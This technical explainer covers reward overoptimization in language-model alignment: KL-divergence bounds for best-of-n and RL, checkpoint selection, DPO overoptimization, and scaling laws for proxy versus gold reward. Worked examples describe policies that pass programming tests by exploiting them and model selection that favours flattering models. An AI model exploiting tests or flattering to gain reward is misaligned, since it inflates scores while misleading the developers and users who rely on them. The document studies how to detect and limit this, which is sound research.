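Best-of-n has nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL. Gui and colleagues derived the optimal policy at each KL and found that its win rate is within one percentage point of best-of-n's. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the optimal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. The result doesn't extend to expected reward, which depends on the size of each win. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which best-of-n was suboptimal for expected reward, and analyzes win rate instead.

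An alternative is to keep sampling until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of reference responses pass, each of them becomes 1/w times as probable, so the largest and average log ratios both equal ln(1/w). At a KL of 1.84 nats, this method wins 92% of comparisons, against 94% for best-of-16, but it needs only about 6 draws on average. Best-of-n wins more often at a given KL, while the threshold method wins more often for a given amount of computation. The threshold method also sets no fixed limit on how much more probable a response can become. If only one response in a million passes, the developer may have to draw a million samples, and the passing responses become a million times as probable.

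### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses but picks one at random, favoring higher-scoring ones with probability proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is a temperature. At a very low temperature the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high one it is the same as sampling from the reference.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved an upper bound on the KL of soft best-of-n. If rewards range from 0 to R and the temperature is T, the KL is at most ln[n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/T))]. With n = 16 and R = 1, the bound is 0.90 nats at T = 1 and 2.68 nats at T = 0.2. As T approaches zero, it rises to ln 16 = 2.77 nats, which is looser than the ordinary best-of-n formula. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n depends on the reward's scale, so a temperature that suits one reward model may be too high or too low for another.

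Aminian and colleagues tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on prompts designed to expose safety weaknesses. They used a language model as the judge in place of the gold reward. When they selected responses with a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. In theory, ordinary best-of-n is better when the reward model has no error, because softening then gives up reward for no benefit.

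### Training on the winners

Best-of-n multiplies the computation needed for every answer by n. Developers can do the extra computation during training instead, by teaching the model to write in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected.

The simplest way to train a model to imitate best-of-n is to fine-tune it on the winning responses, as Meta did with Llama 2. This minimizes the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the model, which is an average over the winners. Leaving half the model's probability on poor responses adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to that average, so the loss penalizes them only weakly. Gui and colleagues found that the method improved only marginally on the starting model, and call it data-inefficient because it discards all the losing responses.

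Gui and colleagues' own method also uses the worst of the n responses. From the ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹, they calculate that training should widen the average gap in log-probability between the best and worst responses by (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or 18.1 nats for n = 8. Training therefore has a definite target that depends only on n. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the resulting model won far more often than models from other training methods whose answers had changed as little in length. The researchers also observed large differences in length that their KL estimates did not reflect, and they see this as a reason to set the pressure through n.

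Sessa and colleagues instead use distillation, training the model to match the best-of-n distribution directly. Their objective combines both directions of KL. One direction averages over the model's own responses, so it heavily penalizes poor ones. For n = 16, the median response is 7.6 nats less probable under best-of-n than under the reference model. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, an equal mix of the two directions reduced both divergences, while training on winners alone lagged in reward.

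*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that after one round of distillation, the model can be at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting policy. Repeated rounds can exceed that limit. The best of n samples from a best-of-n policy has the same distribution as the best of n² samples from the original policy, so M rounds of exact distillation match best-of-nᴹ. For example, ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

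| | One round of best-of-2 | Sum over ten rounds | Best-of-1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n (bits) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| KL formula (nats) | 0.19 | 1.93 | 5.93 |

The log n measure adds up exactly over the rounds but, as with reference resets in RL, the ten KL readings sum to only a third of the total drift.

Sessa and colleagues distilled best-of-2 repeatedly, using a slowly moving average of the model's weights as the starting point for each update. Reward leveled off with one-round distillation, sooner for smaller n, but kept rising with repeated distillation, as the model's KL from the original rose steadily. Google used the repeated method to train its Gemma 1.1 models. Trainers using it don't have to choose n or a penalty strength in advance, but the amount of optimization pressure then depends on when they stop.

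Best-of-n selection can make a habit at most n times as common, but this limit doesn't necessarily hold for a model fine-tuned on the selected outputs. If many of those outputs share a habit, fine-tuning can make it more than n times as common on prompts outside the training set. Trainers who want to know how far the fine-tuned model has drifted therefore have to measure the drift rather than infer it from n.

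Developers can also train a model specifically for best-of-n sampling at inference. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes how such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, since only one of the n has to be good. The model's own KL then understates the drift in what users see, because selection can make a response up to n times more probable than it is under the model alone.

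### Selection among checkpoints and runs

Developers usually train several models with different learning rates and random seeds, save checkpoints along the way, and keep the model with the best score. If that score is the proxy reward, this is best-of-m selection over whole models, where m is the number of candidates, and KL measurements do not capture this selection.

Using scores to choose which of m candidate models to ship adds at most ln m nats of optimization pressure compared with choosing at random. A random choice ships each candidate with probability 1/m, so choosing by score can make any particular model at most m times as likely to ship. For 20 candidates, the limit is 3.0 nats. A sweep over 10 settings with 5 seeds each and 20 checkpoints per run gives 1,000 candidates, which raises the limit to 6.9 nats.

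Suppose a developer trains 50 models that differ only in their random seed. Each has a 2% chance of learning to flatter users, and the proxy reward ranks flattering models first. A developer who trains only one model ships a flattering model 2% of the time, but one who keeps the best of 50 does so 64% of the time. If every run ends at a KL divergence of 5 nats from the reference model, the shipped model measures 5 nats in both cases. That measurement is correct, but it doesn't show how many other models the developer rejected.

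Choosing among m models applies at most ln m nats of selection. Neighboring checkpoints of one run are nearly identical, so a hundred of them may offer no more real choice than a handful of separate runs. Choosing among 1,000 models applies at most 6.9 nats to all the chosen model's answers together, whereas best-of-1,000 on individual responses applies up to 6.9 nats to each answer. Model selection therefore can't tailor thousands of separate answers to the proxy, but it can select for a general trait, such as flattery or long-windedness, that shows up in all of them.

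Selection also inflates the winning score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that optimizing a language model against a reward model behaves much like picking one of many normally distributed candidates using noisy evidence. They trace part of the mathematics to research on selection bias in data analysis. The same bias affects choosing among checkpoints. If 20 independently trained models are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the winner's score is on average 1.9 standard deviations of that noise above its true value.

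Developers can limit both effects with little extra work. They can record m alongside the KL so that others can see how much selection took place. They can also score the chosen model once more, on fresh prompts and with a measure that played no part in the choice, to estimate its quality without the selection bias. Fresh prompts alone aren't enough, because they don't reveal a flaw in the proxy.

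## Reward gain as a measure, and the divergence it needs

Reward gain is the rise in average reward over the reference policy on the same prompts, whereas KL divergence and log n measure how far outputs have shifted. The gain is called proxy gain when calculated with the proxy reward and gold gain when calculated with the gold reward. Under most rewards, a given gain requires at least a certain amount of KL divergence.

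### Putting rewards on a common scale

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions, so an average score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

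The unit matters as much as the zero point. Suppose the gain is 0.8 under each of two reward models. Under the first, the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gain is 1.6 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the average response after training scores higher than about 95% of the reference policy's responses. Under the second, the standard deviation is 2, so the gain is 0.4 standard deviations and the average response scores higher than only about 66%.

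Developers also have to choose between the standard deviation of rewards across the whole dataset and the standard deviation within a single prompt. Some prompts get high scores whatever the response, which widens the spread across the dataset. If prompt averages have a standard deviation of 2 and the responses to each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation across the dataset is 2.24. A raw gain of 1.5 is then 1.5 standard deviations within a prompt but 0.67 across the dataset. Training changes the responses and not the prompts, so the standard deviation within a prompt is the one that matters for the bound below.

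Proxy and gold scores can be compared only on a shared scale. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out comparisons. On such a scale, if the proxy score rises by 1.5 and the gold score rises by 1.0, a third of the apparent improvement is absent from the gold reward.

### How much gain a given divergence allows

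Let p be the trained policy, q the reference policy, K the KL divergence KL(p‖q), μ the average reward under the reference, and G the gain. If rewards under the reference have Gaussian-like tails with scale σ, then

G ≤ σ√(2K)

Mroueh derives this bound for language models from standard results in probability theory, and Aouad and colleagues give a shorter proof for normally distributed rewards. Both rely on the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the response:

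E_p[f] ≤ K + ln E_q[e^f]

Here E_p and E_q are averages over the responses of p and q. To see why the inequality holds, subtract K from the average of f under p and combine the logarithms:

E_p[f] − K = Σ p(y) ln [q(y)e^f(y) / p(y)]

The right-hand side is an average of logarithms. The logarithm curves downward, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. In that last average p(y) cancels, so the right-hand side is at most ln Σ q(y)e^f(y), which is ln E_q[e^f].

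Now set f = t(r − μ), where r is the reward and t is any positive number. The average of f under p is tG, so

tG ≤ K + ln E_q[e^(t(r−μ))]

The assumption about tails enters here. "Gaussian-like", or sub-Gaussian, means that the last term is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this limit exactly. Dividing by t gives

G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the lowest value of the right-hand side is also a valid limit. With K = 2 and σ = 1, t = 1 gives 2.5, t = 2 gives 2, and t = 4 gives 2.5 again. In general, the right-hand side is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2) and their sum is σ√(2K).

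A KL of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a gain of 4σ requires at least 8 nats, because the minimum KL grows with the square of the gain. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because before the last step of the derivation it is linear in K.

The proof applies to a policy obtained by any method. Mroueh points out that no better algorithm can exceed the ceiling, since the ceiling depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy. The same proof works for the gold reward with its own σ, so a divergence of K nats also limits how much real improvement is possible.

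Some policies reach the ceiling. When rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β gains σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, it gains 2 for 2 nats, exactly the maximum. Best-of-n comes close:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain with normal rewards | Ceiling, σ√(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ |
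| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

Best-of-16 reaches 92% of its ceiling. Put the other way, a gain of 1.77σ needs at least 1.56 nats, and best-of-16 uses 1.84.

### Gains measured during training

Researchers saw the square-root relationship between reward and KL divergence in training curves before the theory was applied to language models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted reward against √KL for models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the curves were roughly straight for much of training. Their KL penalty was so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary, so the pattern describes nearly unrestricted RL.

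Their explanation concerns small changes to a policy. KL is zero at the starting point and can't be negative, so at first it grows with the square of the change. Reward usually grows in proportion to the change, because nobody has yet optimized the starting policy for that reward. In the yes-or-no policy, suppose "yes" earns 1 and "no" earns 0. Moving the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.1 in reward and gives a KL of 0.020 nats. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 doubles the gain to 0.2, but the KL is 0.082 nats, about four times as large. The argument can still hold at each token of a long response when the total KL is tens of nats, because that total can consist of small changes at many tokens.

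Bai and colleagues also guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on reward at each KL. Mroueh's theorem establishes a limit of that shape, but its slope of σ√2 need not match that of any particular run. A run can follow a straight line well below the limit if much of its KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

Bai and colleagues conjectured that if the lines for different model sizes are parallel, a developer could train a small model and use its slope to predict the reward of a larger one. The lines were roughly parallel when they used the same reward model throughout. They also wondered whether the straight part of the curve corresponds to RL concentrating the model on behavior it already had, with departures from it marking new skills. Gao and colleagues also found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL, but their RL curves bent at low KL,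 and a straight line did not fit their best-of-n proxy scores well enough to extrapolate.

### Rewards with heavier tails

The σ√(2K) ceiling does not apply if very high rewards are more common than a Gaussian-like tail allows. For tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh gives the ceiling as σ√(2K) + cK, where c is larger for tails that fall more slowly. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the ceiling on reward gain rises from 2 to 3 at a divergence of 2 nats, and from 4 to 8 at 8 nats.

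*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tails heavier than exponential. It describes a tail by a number θ, where the chance of a reward above x falls roughly as exp(−x^θ). A normal tail has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and heavier tails have θ below 1. When the upper tail is heavy, the average of e^(t(r−μ)) in the proof is infinite, so the proof gives no ceiling. Reward can then grow without limit even at a tiny KL.

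Zhang and colleagues recover a ceiling on reward gain by replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which gives large probability ratios more weight. The new ceiling grows as the divergence raised to the power 1/θ. This means square-root growth for normal tails (θ = 2), linear growth for exponential tails (θ = 1), and quadratic growth for θ = 0.5. When n is large, best-of-n has a Rényi divergence of about ln n, so squaring n roughly doubles the divergence. This multiplies the ceiling by about 1.4 with normal tails and about 4 with θ = 0.5.

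These results describe how fast gains can grow, but they are less useful for setting a budget because the new ceiling contains constants that keep it well above zero even if the policy hasn't changed.

Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for one set of experiments. That makes σ√(2K) a reasonable guide for ordinary responses. But a developer who estimates σ from a few thousand reference responses learns almost nothing about the scores of one-in-a-million responses, and training can make such responses common.

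### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a pass-or-fail checker, the natural measure of gain is the rise in the pass rate. Raw rewards can still differ in scale. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason, gives +1 for an answer equivalent to the known solution and −1 otherwise, so a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 90% is a gain of 1.4, instead of the 0.7 it would be with rewards of 1 and 0.

The ceiling derived above applies here, since any reward between 0 and 1 has Gaussian-like tails with σ of at most 0.5. It implies that a gain of 0.7 needs at least 0.98 nats. With only two scores, though, an exact minimum is available. To raise a pass rate from a to b, a policy needs at least

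K ≥ b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)]

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this by merging all passing responses into one outcome and all failing responses into another. Merging can't raise the KL (the data-processing inequality), as with tied scores in best-of-n, so the KL over full responses is at least this two-outcome KL. For a rise in pass rate from 20% to 90%, the formula gives 0.9 ln 4.5 + 0.1 ln 0.125 = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.15 nats.

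| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Least KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.15 |
| 1% | 90% | 3.82 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 7.96 |

Even a problem that the reference model solves once in 10,000 attempts needs only about 8 nats of divergence to be solved reliably. *Mining or Synthesis?* nevertheless treats the larger values as a warning. If a developer samples heavily to find rare correct solutions and then trains the model to produce them reliably, the model has to diverge a lot from the reference on those problems.

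A policy reaches the minimum divergence if it changes the overall pass rate but keeps the relative probabilities within the passing responses and within the failing responses the same. When the pass rate rises from 20% to 90%, every passing response becomes 4.5 times as probable and every failing response one eighth as probable. Best-of-n sampling with a checker and random tie-breaking changes the probabilities in this way, and ten draws raise a 20% pass rate to 89%.

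RL usually uses more KL than the reward gain requires. If a run raises the pass rate from 20% to 90% with a measured KL of 20 nats, about 19 of those nats are above the minimum needed for that gain. Some of the excess may come from changes in wording or format, but some may come from changes that helped the model reach the higher pass rate. Best-of-n uses a checker to select responses that pass, while a trained model has to favor correct answers as it writes. It may manage this only by working through more steps or checking its results, and either habit changes the text considerably. A large excess is therefore a reason to look at which tokens changed, but it doesn't prove that the drift was wasteful.

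Researchers should compute the minimum divergence for each problem before averaging. Suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 40% to 100% and on another from 0.1% to 80%. The average pass rate goes from 20% to 90%, and the minimum computed from those averages is 1.15 nats. The minimums for the separate problems are 0.92 and 5.03 nats, which average 2.97. Using the average pass rates would make the run look less efficient than it was.

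### Comparing RL with best-of-n

Gao and colleagues optimized the same kind of proxy reward with RL and with best-of-n, and found that RL used far more KL. Gold reward rose and later declined at higher KL under RL than under best-of-n. They attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n always draws from the initial policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each RL step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

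With normally distributed rewards, the gain from best-of-16 is within 8% of the bound, so other methods can do only slightly better at the same KL. They can do much worse, for example by changing wording and format that the reward ignores. An RL run that gained 1.77σ at 20 nats would have used about 13 times the minimum KL needed for that gain.

RL and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. RL still needs a larger proxy gain at first to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaks at a higher level. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. They suggest proxy reward as another possible measure because both methods directly maximize it.

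A KL budget tuned on one method therefore doesn't transfer to another. If gold reward peaks at 6 nats under best-of-n, a trainer who stops RL at 6 nats may give up most of the available improvement. KL is still informative within a single method, and Gao and colleagues found consistent trends when they varied the reward model's size.

Researchers still often compare RL algorithms by plotting reward against KL. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that reward alone is misleading, because a policy may have reached it through an unreasonably large KL. The paper's method, which spreads a response's reward over its tokens, earned more reward than standard RLHF at almost every KL. In the standard runs, KL overshot and then fell back, so a rule that stops training at a fixed KL could have ended them too early.

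Such plots can be noisy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared two RL algorithms by varying the KL penalty and recording the reward and KL at the end of each run. Runs with higher KL did not consistently earn more reward, which the paper attributes to considerable noise in training. Without repeated runs, a small gap between two algorithms on such a plot is weak evidence that one is better.

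These plots show an algorithm's efficiency, which is how much proxy reward it gains for a given KL divergence. A more efficient algorithm doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably increase the gold reward. A fair comparison of two methods therefore also needs the gold gain, measured at the same proxy gain or at each method's best checkpoint.

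### When reward gain misleads

Reward gain stops being informative when scores reach the top of their range. A policy that passes every test can't gain any more reward from those tests, but training on another reward can still change it, and only KL will measure that change.

Learned rewards can also saturate on one goal before another. Bai and colleagues trained a policy on prompts that tested helpfulness and prompts that tried to provoke harmful answers. The harmlessness score rose into the upper tail of scores in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score stayed within the usual range. Earlier policies had given exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and underoptimized helpfulness. An average over all prompts would have hidden this,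 so developers need to report gains separately for each goal.

Proxy gain also tends to overstate the improvement as training continues. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and then trained the policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores were similar up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This check is cheaper than collecting new human judgments, but it can miss flaws that both reward models share.

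Mroueh's analysis of best-of-n implies that if the proxy reward is within ε of the gold reward on every response, the proxy gain and gold gain of best-of-16 differ by at most 1.56ε. This condition is hard to meet, because ε is large if the proxy scores even one kind of response far too high.

Cheating is harder to detect because reward gain doesn't depend on how the policy earned the reward. Suppose a reference policy solves 19.9% of programming tasks properly, passes another 0.1% by exploiting the tests, and fails the remaining 80%. One training run raises proper solutions to about 90%. A second run leaves proper solutions at about 20% and raises exploits to 70%. Both runs have a pass rate of 90% and a proxy gain of 0.7, but the second has almost no gold gain.

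The first run needs a KL of at least 1.15 nats, while the second needs at least 4.4 because it makes a rare behavior 700 times as common. The extra KL is in principle a warning sign, but changes of wording can easily hide it in a long response. The difference also shrinks if the reference already exploits the tests often. When half of its passes are exploits, raising exploits from 10% to 80% needs only 1.46 nats. To tell the two runs apart, a developer has to read the solutions or run tests that the policy never trained on.

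## How much pressure a proxy reward withstands

Reading a model's solutions shows whether a finished training run went wrong. Developers also want to know in advance how far they can optimize a proxy reward before the gold reward starts to fall. To find this point, researchers have increased optimization pressure step by step and scored the same responses with both a proxy and a gold reward model.

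### The founding experiment

In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. They used OpenAI's setup for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human-written answers. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers from this policy, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

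The researchers optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in a separate experiment that tested its effect.

Under both methods, gold reward clearly rises and then falls when averaged over many prompts, but it is erratic on single prompts. For example, given the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

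### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R(d) the gold gain. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β describes how fast that benefit diminishes. Each method has its own values of α and β. This β is unrelated to the β that weights a KL penalty.

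Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For RL, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β exp(α/β − 1). The coefficients in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | RL (α = 0.7, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 6.05 |
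| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 36.6 nats |
| Gold gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 270 nats |

Under these laws, a developer who stops at a fraction f of the best d gets a share f(2 − f) of the peak gain with best-of-n and f(1 − ln f) with RL. These shares don't depend on the coefficients.

| KL relative to the best value | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, RL |
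|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Training to half the optimal KL divergence loses less true reward than training to twice the optimum, so a developer who is unsure where true reward peaks should err toward stopping early.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the law then accurately predicted new results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the RL law is weaker because they chose its form after seeing the full curves, then checked whether a fit to the low-KL part predicted the rest. The RL law also can't be right near the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which avoids this problem, but that version extrapolated much worse.

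The RL peak is also very sensitive to β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 37 nats to 148. A developer who fits the law to early data from a run could therefore fit them closely and still badly misjudge where the peak will be.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies withstood more pressure. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, the same α fitted every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. Under the RL law, a larger reward model gives about the same improvement early on but keeps helping for longer. Gao and colleagues interpret the falling β as greater robustness to outputs unlike the training data.

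More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Training for four passes over a small dataset gave the same gold reward as a single pass, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand the same optimization pressure, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If this is true, a developer could use that loss to compare proxies before running any RL.

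Policy size mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence that a stronger policy exploits a proxy no faster. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites experiments in which more capable models did widen the gap between proxy and intended reward.

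### Preference training without a reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses with a recorded preference. It increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. The implicit reward for a response is the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a penalty coefficient. A smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from the reference model.

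Direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using seven penalty coefficients. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rate replaced the gold reward. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Models with loose KL limits often did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

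The RL law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the RL law. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which law describes it.

Model size mattered more in direct methods. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL at the same settings and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. This need not conflict with the earlier result on policy size, because in direct methods one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

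Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that very different policies can minimize DPO's loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The data contain one comparison that favors A over B and one that favors B over A. The loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and puts 99% on C, which no annotator saw.

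Overoptimization is hard to detect from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. With a tight KL budget, the implicit reward followed length more closely. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features in the data. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

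### How the budget should grow with data

Gao and colleagues left open how a KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose that, with M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gold gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

Their theory uses a simplified model of the problem. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of responses suitable. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come, and the starting policy has no information about reward. For any method of using the data,

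gold gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the upper bound already derived for any reward with Gaussian-like tails. The part with M comes from counting the responses compared. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M of them, and on average at most 2pM of those suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. At best, a policy can pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected advantage of that pick is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

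Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. The policy compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and gives a full ranking. If the budget allows, choosing the highest-ranked suitable response achieves nearly σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))). For large M, this expression and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels leave the ceiling unchanged, but a policy may need more comparisons to approach it.

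The recommended budget is therefore about ln(pM) nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one allows divergence beyond what the data can guide. The next table shows the ceiling for p = 1%, an invented value.

| Comparisons | ln(1 + 2pM), nats | Ceiling on gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.87σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.58σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17σ |
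| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.69σ |

Ten times more data adds about 2.3 nats (ln 10) to the budget, enough for ten times as many samples in best-of-n. The gain grows slowly, and in the table the first tenfold increase in data raises its ceiling by 25% and the third by 12%. The formula for the guaranteed gain uses √M in place of M, so by this more cautious measure ten times more data supports only 1.15 extra nats.

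This theory explains why gains level off but not why gold reward falls. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy is the best estimate of gold reward that the data allow. The average proxy reward of the chosen responses then equals their average gold reward, so more pressure can't make the results worse, as it can with a trained reward model.

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of these responses. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward that each proxy achieved at any n.

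With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons increased gold reward more than going from 30,000 to 300,000. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the same samples that approximates KL-penalized RL.

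The fits don't establish the exact formula. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the √log M formula explained 95% to 96% of the variation, and the straight line did slightly better in both tests of the smallest proxy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log M is nearly linear in log M over this range. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, however, √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin.

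The budget rule has less support than the law for gold gain, because the fits relate M to the height of the peak and not to the KL at which it occurs. The share p is also unknown for real prompts, so the theory predicts how a budget should change with more data but not what its initial value should be. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may not apply to collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. They also did not train a policy with RL. A developer who has tuned a KL budget on one dataset could reasonably raise it by 1 to 2 nats after collecting ten times more data, then check the gold reward again.

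### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

A developer with access to some gold scores can look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds the best n for best-of-n, or the best temperature for soft best-of-n. It works in four steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference policy.
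2. Score each one with both the proxy and the gold reward.
3. Replace the proxy scores with quantiles u between 0 and 1.
4. Find the setting at which a little more pressure neither raises nor lowers the average gold reward.

For best-of-n, the last step means solving

∫ gold(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where gold(u) is the gold reward at proxy quantile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above u = e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 16, this point is 0.94, so a slight increase in n makes the top 6% of responses more probable and the rest less so. At the peak, the gold reward gained from the top responses equals the gold reward lost from the others.

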